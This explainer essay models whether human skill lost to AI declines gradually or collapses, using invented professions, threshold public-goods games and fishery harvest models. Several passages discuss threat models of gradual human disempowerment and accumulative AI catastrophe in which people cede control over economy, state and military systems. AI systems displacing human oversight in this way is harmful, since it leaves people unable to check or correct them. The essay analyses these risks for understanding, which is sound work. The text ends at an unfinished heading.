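# Does human competence lost to AI erode gradually or collapse past a threshold?

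## What separates gradual erosion from collapse

Deskilling is the loss of skill that follows when a machine takes over work that people used to do. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, traces the worry about it to the factory machinery of the late 19th century. The worry now covers more kinds of work, because AI systems draft contracts, read X-rays and write software, tasks that used to take years of training. As people hand over such work, fewer of them keep the ability to do it unaided. That ability might decline gradually as people use it less, or it might hold up for a while and then collapse.

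### How a society holds competence

Competence here means the ability of a society, organisation or profession to do a task, or to check and repair the work, without AI. Most of it lies with practitioners, the people who can do the task unaided to a working standard. Documents and tools hold some of the rest, but rarely enough to rebuild a trade, because much of any skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and supervision and nobody has fully written down. For example, a textbook can explain how to tie off a blood vessel, but a trainee learns how hard to pull from a supervising surgeon.

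Competence is a stock that grows as newcomers finish their training and shrinks as practitioners retire, change jobs or get rusty. It can look healthy long after the yearly losses begin to exceed the gains. In a hypothetical profession of 100 practitioners, 4 per cent retire each year and four trainees qualify, so the headcount is steady. If AI takes over the junior work and employers halve their intake to two, the headcount will fall towards 50, where retirements would also be two a year. But it will still be about 91 after five years and just under 60 after forty.

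AI can also cut the inflow of new practitioners even when a firm keeps hiring as before. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while the same systems can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. This can happen without anyone intending it. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) describes a customer-service chatbot that starts by drafting replies for staff, then handles whole categories of enquiry and may end by replacing a tier of the service. Each step makes sense on cost, but together they erode what the organisation's people can do and learn.

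The skills that matter here are the ones people need to check AI work, repair it when it is wrong, or replace it when the system fails or its supplier withdraws it. Many other skills can be lost without harm, as few armies have needed archers since gunpowder replaced them. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University proposes a short list of "non-negotiable" skills for everyone, such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Professionals need considerably more. A radiologist, for example, must be able to read a scan alone to tell when the software has misread one. The case for keeping a human skill is weaker where a second, independent machine can do the checking, although someone still has to decide which machine to trust when the two disagree.

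### Ways a stock can fall

Linear depletion is the loss of a constant amount per period. Gradual erosion is a decline that stays in proportion to its cause and reverses when the cause goes away. The invented profession erodes gradually. If intake falls by a quarter, the headcount drifts towards 75; if intake falls by half, the headcount drifts towards 50. If employers go back to four trainees a year, the headcount climbs slowly back towards 100.

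A provision threshold is the minimum number of contributors needed for anyone to get a shared benefit. If a hospital needs five surgeons to run a round-the-clock emergency rota and one of the five leaves, patients abruptly lose the night service. Replacing that surgeon restores it, so an abrupt loss is poor evidence that the loss is permanent.

A renewal threshold is the stock below which losses exceed replacement, so that decline causes further decline. Ecologists see a version of this in small animal populations and call it depensation, or an Allee effect. Growth per head falls as the population gets smaller, for instance because scattered animals fail to find mates. Skilled work has a counterpart, because training new practitioners requires existing ones.

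One extra rule gives the invented profession such a threshold. Suppose its training school needs 60 working practitioners to teach and examine. Below 60, the school shuts and only one trainee a year qualifies, through informal apprenticeship. With intake halved, the headcount falls below 60 in year 40. If employers return to full hiring in year 38, the profession recovers. If they wait until year 41, only one practitioner a year qualifies while more than two retire, so the headcount falls towards 25 and stays there.

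That move to a different stable state is called tipping. It happens when a stock crosses a renewal threshold, or when conditions change so much that the high state no longer exists. The example also shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing the cause does not undo the loss, because recovery has a different threshold. During the decline, any intake above 2.4 trainees a year would have kept the profession above 60. During recovery, employers may want to hire four, but only one qualifies, so the profession needs more than 1.4 extra practitioners a year from elsewhere, perhaps abroad, until the school can reopen.

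The school is also a shared benefit with a provision threshold. Its closure is hard to reverse only because it stops the supply of new practitioners. The collapse of the hospital rota would also be hard to reverse if the four remaining surgeons resigned, or if trainees could learn emergency surgery nowhere else. All these numbers are made up. Some published models of human skill under AI produce thresholds, but whether real professions have them is an empirical question.

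### Three stocks with the same early record

The table shows three stocks that start at 100. The first loses 2 a year. The second loses 2 per cent of what is left each year. The third loses 2 a year until it reaches 60 and then halves every year.

| Year | Loses 2 a year | Loses 2 per cent a year | Loses 2 a year to 60, then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 90.4 | 90 |
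| 10 | 80 | 81.7 | 80 |
| 15 | 70 | 73.9 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 66.8 | 60 |
| 22 | 56 | 64.1 | 15 |
| 25 | 50 | 60.3 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 40 | 54.5 | 0.1 |

The first and third columns are identical for twenty years, so nobody could tell them apart from those figures alone. The second differs from them by 0.4 points at year 5 and 1.7 points at year 10, which a rough survey of skills would miss. To tell all three apart in time, an observer would need to know something about the mechanism, such as who trains the newcomers and how many teachers the training needs.

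This matters for proposals to detect trouble by tracking trends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control over military systems might escape notice until people have ceded authority, and suggests detection methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies. Those methods would detect a decline, but extending the third column's first twenty years in a straight line reproduces the first column. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, is more pessimistic about detection and told Communications of the ACM that deskilling and its fallout "will be visible only in hindsight".

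The table shows how fast a decline happens, but not whether anyone could reverse it. Even a steady loss of 2 per cent a year can be permanent if the last people who know a technique are dying one by one.

The harm done by delay depends on whether competence erodes gradually or collapses. Under gradual erosion, acting ten years late means ten more years of loss and a longer recovery, but the remedy still works. With a renewal threshold, delay does little harm until a date that nobody can identify from the record, after which the same remedy fails. The correction window is the period in which a stated remedy would still restore the earlier level of competence. Gradual erosion leaves this window open, but crossing a renewal threshold closes it, possibly while the figures still look no worse than they would under steady decline.

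### Does a slow process leave time to correct it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental AI adoption could end in an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the economy, culture and the state. The paper gives two reasons why these systems now serve people tolerably well. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that dependence and weakens people's ability to steer. The argument doesn't require hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Competition is enough, because firms and states that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that don't.

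The part of the argument closest to competence is what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, even if no machine can do it yet, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it, so they put the money into AI instead. Having fewer skilled people then makes the switch to AI both more likely and more necessary. A renewal threshold requires a self-reinforcing loop like this one, but the loop does not guarantee a threshold. It may die out if experts become scarce and their pay rises enough to attract trainees.

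Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice the loss of human influence and coordinate to stop it, because pressure on one system spills into the others and a repair in one place can do damage elsewhere. If a state supports citizens whose work AI has replaced, those citizens come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on their taxes. They conclude that the process may undermine the usual ways of correcting course, though they think intervention is possible now. They list where the tipping points lie as an open research question, so "irreversible" is an inference from how the feedbacks should work, not a measured result. People can also lose influence without losing competence. A country might be full of capable engineers who have no say over how anyone uses AI. But losing competence can weaken influence, because people who cannot judge a system's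 work are badly placed to direct it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's effects to unfold much more like those of electrification. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". As the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises their reasoning, the pace depends on adoption, which has to wait for infrastructure, institutions and people to adapt. If so, some adjustment happens as part of adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track", and he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion.

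That is a good reason to expect valuable time to respond, but it is less reassuring for skills because a profession also takes decades to turn over. The invented profession's fatal decline lasted forty years, and for most of that time the headcount gave little cause for alarm. A slow decline helps if somebody is monitoring the profession's intake and training.

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic for different reasons, none of which depends on the process being slow. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he calls the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control, expects AI to be decentralised with plenty of human ownership, and sees no real argument that AIs would collude against people. He thinks "checks and balances forever" is by far the likelier equilibrium.

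In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the argument never needed collusion, because each owner hands decisions to AI in response to rivals doing the same. He adds that "gradual" may still mean only a few years. He also distinguishes the disaster from an earlier point of no return, after which no plausible way out remains, though he grants that this point is probably something of a continuum. Cowen's checks and balances seem to protect competence only partly. Rival AI suppliers let a customer switch and let one system check another, but they do not train anyone, and competitive pressure gives a firm one more reason to stop paying for apprentices.

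### Slow build-up with a sudden end

Gradual erosion and collapse can also be two phases of one process. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the usual picture of AI catastrophe, a single decisive event caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the disruptions start locally, spread through connected systems and amplify each other. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to add to the instability than to be absorbed.

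Her illustration is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have been getting worse for years. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and markets, public order and international cooperation fail in turn. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control in much the same terms and classes it as non-linear.

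Unlike the collapse in Kasirzadeh's account, failure past a renewal threshold needs no trigger. The profession in the example fails through ordinary retirements. Kasirzadeh's account, applied to skills, fits a hospital where few staff can still work without AI and everything runs normally until a long outage. The harm to patients is sudden, though the weakness behind it may be years old. Whether the hospital can then rebuild the skill depends on whether enough people remain to teach it.

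She considers the objection that so many interacting effects are impossible to track, and replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor for critical thresholds and early warning signals. She leaves it to other work to locate those thresholds and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse. He finds it implausible, given the historical record, that societies would slide towards disaster without reflecting on their condition or resisting. This is the most direct defence of the idea that people would notice. He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and possibly major conflict rather than a smooth correction, with futures that branch, reverse or jump.

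The charge is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks what signs might show that corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. The strength and durability of the corrective responses remain in dispute. Loss of skill gives a particular reason to doubt their durability. Mass layoffs give people something to organise against, but a loss of skill does not while the profession's results still look fine. The people most likely to notice slipping standards are the profession's own practitioners, whose number is falling.

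## Models of shared goods and fish stocks

Economists and fisheries scientists worked out decades ago how a shared stock holds up or fails. Public-goods models cover the decision to keep up a skill when one person does the work and everyone benefits. Fishery models cover how a stock is replaced and what happens when losses exceed replacement. In both kinds of model, a small change in the assumptions can turn a gradual decline into a collapse.

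### A skill that needs 20 keepers

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Some professional skills are partly public goods. If enough staff at a water plant can run it by hand, they protect everyone in the town, including colleagues who never learned how, against a software failure.

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models a group whose members each decide whether to make a fixed contribution to a shared good. The group gets the whole good if the number of contributors reaches a threshold, and none of it otherwise. Contributors beyond the threshold add nothing, which is why *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) uses the older name "step good".

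Suppose a group has 100 members. Each member who keeps a skill gives up 1 unit of value in time and income, and every member gains 2 units if at least 20 of them keep it. A member's best choice depends on how many others keep the skill. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, McBride (2004) calls the three possible situations "lost cause", "pivotal" and "redundant".

| Other members who keep the skill | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from dropping it |
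|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer (lost cause) | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 19 (pivotal) | 1 | 0 |
| 20 or more (redundant) | 1 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no member can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Exactly 20 members keeping the skill is an equilibrium, because each of them gets 1 and would get 0 by dropping out, while each of the other 80 gets 2 and would get 1 by joining. Nobody keeping the skill is also an equilibrium, because a member who kept it alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. No other number is an equilibrium. If more than 20 members keep the skill, any one of them would do better by stopping. The same is true if between 1 and 19 keep it, since that is too few to provide the service and each of them loses 1.

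The group gains 180 when 20 members keep the skill (benefits of 200 less costs of 20) and nothing when nobody does. But getting to 20 is difficult because, as Dufwenberg and Patel (2015) point out in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, the group also has to settle who will do it, and everyone would prefer it to be someone else. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100. Even two players face this difficulty. In the recycling game of *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), the pair must recycle 84 items between them, and any split that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium.

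A linear public good requires no minimum number of keepers. Suppose each keeper adds 0.02 to every member's benefit, so that 100 keepers would again give everyone 2. Each keeper gives up 1 to keep the skill but gets back only 0.02 from their own effort, so they would gain 0.98 by dropping it, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody keeps the skill, even though each of the 100 members would be 1 better off if they all kept it.

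The linear good declines gradually, with each departure lowering every member's payoff by just 0.02, but self-interest still reduces it to nothing. The threshold good collapses below 20 contributors. It can remain stable at exactly 20 because each contributor knows that the service ends if they leave, but one unexpected retirement is then enough to end it.

Most real skills probably fall somewhere in between. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* extends Palfrey and Rosenthal's model to goods where every participant adds something, but less than the one before. Suppose keeping a skill takes effort equal to 1 unit of benefit, and the first keeper adds 1.5 units to everyone's benefit, the second 1.2 and the third 0.9. Two people would find the effort worthwhile and a third would not. A few specialists would keep the skill, though fewer than would be best for the group,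 and they would not face a sudden collapse.

### The odds of making a difference

The equilibrium at 20 requires members to know roughly who else is keeping the skill. In a scattered profession they may have no idea. Suppose each of the 100 members independently keeps it with probability p. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the formula for the chance that a member is pivotal, which here is the chance that exactly 19 of the other 99 keep the skill:

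C(99, 19) × p¹⁹ × (1 − p)⁸⁰

C(99, 19) is the number of ways to pick 19 people from 99. The chance of being pivotal peaks at about 0.10, when p is 19/99, or about 0.19. McBride shows that a member should contribute only if this chance exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, a ratio of 0.5 in this case. At best, keeping the skill brings an expected return of 0.2 for a cost of 1. So if all members follow the same strategy and cannot coordinate, nobody keeps the skill. Any other outcome would require a benefit of about 10, five times as large.

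A smaller group would not help much. With 21 members and 20 needed, the chance that one member's contribution decides the outcome is still at most 0.38. Palfrey and Rosenthal found more generally that equilibria in which people contribute with some probability "disappear" as the number of players grows large.

Nöldeke and Peña illustrate the effect of lower costs with a group of four in which two contributors are needed, the good is worth 1 and contributing costs 0.2. Besides the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, there are now two in which every member contributes with the same probability, about 0.08 in one and about 0.69 in the other. If people gradually switch to whichever choice has been doing better, participation that starts above 0.08 climbs or falls to 0.69, and participation that starts below 0.08 dwindles to nothing. People's choices alone therefore create a renewal threshold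 at 0.08.

Raising the cost of contributing in this small group produces gradual erosion, then collapse. At a cost of 0.2, the group gets the good about 91 per cent of the time. As the cost rises, people contribute less, and that figure falls gradually to about 41 per cent at a cost of 0.44. Just above 0.44, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. Cutting the cost back to 0.2 does not by itself restore the good, because a lone volunteer would bear the cost without producing it. AI could raise the cost of practice if people had to do it in their free time instead of as part of paid work.

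Group size matters for a similar reason. Nöldeke and Peña find that when six contributors are needed and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit, larger groups are less likely to provide the good, because each member can leave the job to more people. The chance of success falls steadily up to 22 members and drops to zero at 23.

### When nobody knows the minimum

A known threshold can help people cooperate. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) suggest that it may act as a focal point, a target people can settle on without much discussion. If everyone in a hospital knows that the night rota needs five surgeons and has only five, each surgeon knows that resigning would leave it one short.

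Uncertainty about the threshold weakens that knowledge. In McBride's model, members know only how likely each possible threshold is, and a keeper is pivotal if the true threshold equals the number of keepers. Suppose the 100 members think the threshold is equally likely to be 19, 20 or 21. However many keep the skill, each keeper has at most a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. Members will keep the skill only if that chance is at least one in two, so nobody keeps it, although the group could have sustained it if the threshold were known.

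Uncertainty about the threshold can instead raise contributions if the good is valuable enough. Suppose the benefit is 20, the cost is still 1, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 16 to 25. A keeper now needs only a one-in-twenty chance of being pivotal and has a one-in-ten chance. There is an equilibrium with 25 keepers, five more than if the threshold were known to be 20, and the extra five are insurance against a higher threshold. McBride proves that, in a large class of cases, more uncertainty raises contributions when the good is worth a lot compared with the cost and lowers them when it is worth little. His laboratory subjects followed this prediction only moderately well.

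*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, by Nitzan and Romano (1990), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, people decide what to give without knowing how much the good will cost. Often, every equilibrium provides too little of the good, and this is always the case if the uncertainty is large enough.

The discouraging case seems more likely to fit ordinary work with AI. Hardly anyone knows how many staff at a hospital or a power company need to be able to work without it, and their skill seems to be worth very little while the software is running well. Caution makes this worse because, as McBride notes, people who dislike risk worry more about wasting effort on a lost cause and less about being redundant. A few visible departures may therefore deter the people who could replace those who left.

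Some changes to the rules help. Palfrey and Rosenthal considered refunding contributors if too few people join. With refunds, as Dufwenberg and Patel explain, a member loses nothing by volunteering, even if nobody else does. An employer could similarly promise to reimburse course fees if too few colleagues sign up to run the service, but it could not give back the two years a trainee spent on the course.

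Dufwenberg and Patel also ask whether goodwill could solve the problem. A wish to repay kindness changes little by itself, because someone outside a group of exactly 20 keepers can do nothing to lighten their load. It can matter when extra volunteers share the work. If seven surgeons join a rota that needs five, each works fewer nights, so joining is a favour to the others. Among people who want to return favours, this can leave a single outcome, in which enough of them take part. The result depends heavily on who feels goodwill towards whom.

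McBride adds that letting people make partial contributions never lowers the expected total benefit. This would favour refresher days over making people choose between a full career and no practice at all, if two half-trained surgeons could do the work of one fully trained surgeon.

### Schaefer's fishery

In these games, people can take up or drop the skill whenever they like. A profession has to be replaced person by person, and for that the better starting point is a fish stock. The standard model comes from Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*:

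dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − harvest

N is the size of the stock and dN/dt is how fast it changes. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the waters can support. The growth rate r is how fast each unit of stock multiplies when there is plenty of room. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the waters are crowded. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is half the carrying capacity.

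With r = 0.4 a year and K = 100, the stock grows fastest when N is 50, by 10 a year. The effect of fishing on the stock depends on the rule that sets the catch.

If boats take a fixed share of the fish, the catch falls whenever the stock falls, and heavier fishing erodes the stock gradually. A harvest of 10 per cent a year leaves a stock of 75, 20 per cent leaves 50 and 30 per cent leaves 25. Fishing beyond the level that gives the best long-run catch wastes effort, but according to lecture notes from IIT Kanpur, the stock still settles at a stable level. It recovers if the boats fish less.

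Under a fixed quota, boats take the same tonnage every year, however many fish are left. With a quota of 9, growth matches the catch at two stock sizes, about 66 and about 34. The larger size is stable. If a bad year cuts the stock from 66 to 60, growth rises to 9.6, more than the boats take, and the stock recovers. The smaller size is unstable. If the stock slips from 34 to 30, growth falls to 8.4, the boats still take 9, and the stock shrinks to zero. So 34 is a renewal threshold, even though fish still breed well at that level.

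As the quota rises, the two equilibria move towards each other, and at a quota of 10 they merge at a stock of 50. With a quota of 11 there is no equilibrium, since the stock can never grow by more than 10. If the quota rises from 9 to 11, a stock that had been steady at 66 falls to 34 in about 25 years, and to zero in under 8 more.

### The same stock under three rules

A mine is a useful comparison because its ore does not renew itself, so steady digging depletes it at a constant rate. All three stocks in the table start at 65.8, which was rounded to 66 earlier. The quota fishery and the proportional fishery both begin with a catch of 11. The mine loses 2 a year, the same rate at which the quota fishery starts to shrink.

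| Year | Fishery, 16.7 per cent of stock a year | Fishery, fixed quota of 11 | Mine, 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| 15 | 58.4 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 25.8 |
| 25 | 58.2 | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 58.2 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| 32 | 58.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The quota fishery has more left than the mine at every date in the table, but it runs out about half a year sooner. Its losses slow at first, from 7.8 in the first five years to 5.6 in the next five and 5.0 in the five after that, because the stock is passing through the sizes at which it grows fastest. As the stock shrinks further, growth falls while the quota stays the same, so losses speed up. An observer in year 15, having seen only the slowdown, could reasonably report that the decline is levelling off.

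The timing of the response matters far more for the quota fishery than for the mine. Halving the mine's output doubles its remaining life whenever the owners do it, and nothing brings the ore back. In the fishery, cutting the quota back to 9 in year 24 saves the stock, which is then about 36 and needs some 35 years to get back to 60. The same cut in year 25 fails, but the stock would take about another 31 years to die out, and for much of that time the managers might believe that their cut had worked.

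A bigger cut would still succeed. In year 25 a quota of 8.9 is just low enough, and by year 30 it has to be below 5.9. Closing the fishery works at any time before the fish run out. If it closed in year 30, with 18 fish left, the original stock would return in about five years. The correction window in this model therefore depends on the remedy, and for a modest cut it closes after 25 years.

Chance makes fixed quotas even riskier. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a teaching text, simulates 2,000 fisheries under a fixed quota and 2,000 with the catch set as a share of the stock, each over 100 years with good and bad breeding years. Both rules aim at the largest sustainable catch and would take the same amount if breeding did not vary. None of the fisheries collapsed when the catch was a share of the stock, but 68.5 per cent did under the fixed quota, because a run of bad years pushed the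 stock below half the carrying capacity, where it could no longer replace the full quota.

*Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) describes making the catch depend on the stock as the simplest form of feedback. An even more protective rule lets boats take only the fish above a set level, and none if the stock is below it. Hilker and Liz (2020) treat this threshold harvesting as the opposite extreme to a fixed quota, with proportional harvesting in between. A hospital could similarly reserve a set number of cases for trainees to handle unaided and give AI only the rest.

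### When stopping is not enough

In Schaefer's equation, even a handful of fish will rebuild the stock once fishing stops. Recovery is less certain under depensation, where each unit of stock grows more slowly as the population thins out. Eide (2011), in *Surplus Production Models and Equilibrium Harvest*, contrasts this with ordinary logistic growth, where each unit grows faster. Recovery takes longer if depensation only slows growth at low numbers, but if growth turns negative below some critical size, a stock that falls below that size can't recover without help.

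A common way to model the severe case is to multiply the growth term by (N/A − 1), where A is the critical size. With A at 20 and no fishing, a stock of 25 grows by about 1.9 a year, while a stock of 15 shrinks by about 1.3. Ending the harvest always worked in the plain model, but here it works only while the stock is above 20. At 15, it merely delays extinction, and recovery requires bringing in enough fish from elsewhere to raise the stock above 20.

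With depensation, proportional harvesting also has a threshold past which the stock collapses. Using the same numbers, taking 30 per cent a year leaves a stable stock of 70, and taking 32 per cent leaves 60. At 33 per cent, no stock above zero is stable, and the population eventually dies out. The earlier conclusion that proportional losses lead to gradual erosion therefore holds only if small populations replace themselves as well as large ones do.

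Lecture notes from the University of Leicester suppose that every fish population has a critical size of this kind and that even moderate fishing might push a stock below it, but add that the facts needed to check this are hard to find. Schaefer also lacked the data to check the basic curve. He wrote that his examples had very little or no data from the early years of the fisheries, and that he would need measurements at several population sizes to verify the form of his equation.

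### What the terms mean in a profession

| In the fishery | In a profession |
|---|---|
| Stock (N) | Practitioners who can work unaided |
| Growth rate (r) | Newcomers each practitioner can train a year, less ordinary retirements |
| Carrying capacity (K) | Practitioners whom the available work and training places can support |
| Harvest | Extra yearly losses because of AI, from departures, cancelled posts and skills gone rusty |
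| Depensation | Training that gets harder per head as the profession shrinks |
| Mine | A group of experts whom nobody is learning from |

A growth rate of 0.4 is more realistic for fish than for surgeons. If every ten practitioners can train one newcomer a year and 4 per cent of the profession retires annually, r is only 0.06. A profession with a carrying capacity of 100 could then sustain a loss of at most 1.5 people a year beyond retirements, compared with 10 a year in the fishery.

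The harvest rule that losses follow also matters. If everyone who uses AI has the same chance of letting their skill lapse in a given year, losses are proportional and shrink with the profession. A company that plans to cut 11 posts a year until further notice imposes a fixed quota. Losses could even grow as practitioners become scarcer, if those who remain are overworked and leave. The proportional rule seems the best fit for skills that fade through disuse and the fixed quota for budget cuts, and a single profession may well face both.

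AI could also cause a profession to collapse without adding to its yearly losses. If machines take over part of the work, the profession's carrying capacity, K, falls. The fishery with a quota of 9 is stable when K is 100. But the largest catch it can sustain is rK/4, which drops below 9 once K is below 90, and the same quota then wipes out the stock.

The training school that shuts when the invented profession falls below 60 practitioners is an example of depensation. The mine fits other cases, such as that of the last engineers who understand an old control system. Each retirement leaves an employer that waits with fewer people to learn from, but it doesn't hasten the other retirements.

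### Where the comparison with fish fails

The harvesting model is easy to apply too broadly. *myPhysmatics* (2025) asserts that it also describes the bankruptcy of companies and, with slight modifications, the downfall of parties, unions and states. A model applied this widely needs independent evidence that its terms correspond to something real in each case. People also differ from fish in ways that affect whether competence erodes gradually or collapses.

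A fish stock at zero stays at zero, but a profession with no practitioners left might restart from textbooks, recordings and old equipment. How well this works depends on how much of the skill is tacit. In the model, records and recruits trained abroad both act like a small flow of fish from outside. Two arrivals a year against a quota of 11 have the same effect as cutting the quota to 9, so they save the stock if they start before it falls to 34. *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) finds that, in a fishery where the catch does not rise in proportion to the stock, a high and a low stable state can both exist only if immigration is below a critical rate. Above that rate, the stock has no second stable state to collapse into.

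Unlike fish, people choose their careers, so higher pay for scarce experts may attract enough trainees to remove a renewal threshold. The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe has the opposite effect, and resembles the lost cause in McBride's game. It can empty a profession that still has enough experts to renew itself.

People have little control over how fast cod breed, but governments and employers can raise a profession's growth rate, r, by paying people to train, and one good teacher can take a class of thirty. A training programme might rebuild a trade from a few remaining practitioners far more quickly than the fishery model allows, provided that some of them can teach and someone is willing to pay before the need is obvious.

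Training time has the opposite effect. Schaefer's equation counts new stock as soon as it grows, whereas a specialist may need ten years to train. If the cut from 11 to 9 took ten years to have any effect, it would have to be ordered by about year 15 instead of about year 25. In year 15 the stock is still above 47 and is losing only about 1 a year, close to the slowest rate in the whole decline.

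## Models of human skill under AI

In 2026 several researchers modelled human skill under AI, with equations for how people learn, forget and decide whether to do the work themselves. All of these models can produce a collapse, but each needs a particular assumption to do so. Without that assumption, the same equations usually give gradual erosion. Nobody has yet measured the quantities that determine which outcome occurs in a real profession, so for now the models are more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting when a collapse would happen.

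### Knowledge as a by-product of effort

People often add to shared knowledge while solving their own problems. A programmer who fixes a rare bug and publishes a note about the fix, for example, helps everyone who meets the bug later. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand. Effort spent learning produces both, but people consider only the benefit to their own case when deciding how much effort to make. AI gives advice about the case and, in the basic model, adds nothing to general knowledge. Better advice improves decisions now, but it also gives people less reason to make the effort that maintains general knowledge.

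The stock of general knowledge, X, follows this rule:

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

X measures how precisely people know the general facts, and E is the new knowledge that everyone's effort adds in a period. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. If Σ² is 1, X can never exceed 1. Keeping X at 0.5 then requires an E of 0.5 each period, while keeping it at 0.1 requires only 0.011.

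A small stock therefore needs little upkeep. But effort also achieves less when people have little general knowledge to combine it with, so they put in less. A small stock recovers if the upkeep it needs shrinks faster than effort does, and disappears if effort shrinks faster.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1 per cent. When X is close to zero, halving it cuts the upkeep to a quarter of its previous level and the payoff from effort to about 71 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls to half its previous level, which is still more than the upkeep requires. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which effort falls to a quarter, the same proportion as the upkeep.

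Below 4, knowledge in the model erodes gradually. Any stock of knowledge above zero moves towards a single lasting level, which falls smoothly as AI becomes more accurate and rises again if AI becomes less accurate. The loss can still be large, since this level approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Above 4, zero knowledge becomes a stable trap. The table compares the two cases in a simplified version of the model, where Σ² is 1 and a person's effort adds only a little to what they know about their own situation. Both cases start with a stock of 0.70, and better AI then lowers the payoff from effort.

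| Fall in the payoff from effort | Lasting stock, elasticity 2 | Lasting stock, elasticity 6 | Renewal threshold, elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 5 per cent | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 7 per cent | 0.67 | 0 | No high state left |
| 50 per cent | 0.39 | 0 | No high state left |

In the first row, with an elasticity of 6, a knowledge stock of exactly 0.15 would stay constant, but this level is unstable. If the stock is slightly higher, people gain more from effort, so they make more of it and the stock rises to 0.70. If it is slightly lower, they make less effort and the stock falls to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the stable level falls and the unstable level rises until they meet. Acemoglu and colleagues call the accuracy at which this happens the complete-collapse threshold. Above it, knowledge falls to zero whatever the starting stock.

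The collapse shows hysteresis. If AI became less accurate after the 7 per cent fall and the payoff returned to its old level, knowledge would recover only if its stock were still above 0.15. Under the policy Acemoglu and colleagues derive, a regulator would first withhold AI advice on individual cases while people rebuild the stock, then allow it with a permanent cap on its accuracy. This policy works only while the stock is above the threshold that applies without AI.

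Sharing knowledge among more people always helps in this model, because each person's effort then benefits more of them. But the complete-collapse accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, because each gain in accuracy cuts the payoff from effort by a large factor, and only a much bigger community can make up for it. With an elasticity of 6, each tenfold increase in the size of an already large community adds about 0.77 to the accuracy it can withstand, on a scale where 1 means that the AI's typical error is as large as the margin for a correct answer.

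The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the basic model's assumption that halving effort halves the contribution to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider contributions that fall less steeply. If contributions fall only with the square root of effort, as when a short note on a problem is nearly as useful as a long one, the critical elasticity is 8. If they fall with the square of effort, it is 2. A measured elasticity of 5 could therefore be above or below the critical value, and telling which would require measuring how private effort turns into public knowledge.

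### Could AI replenish the stock?

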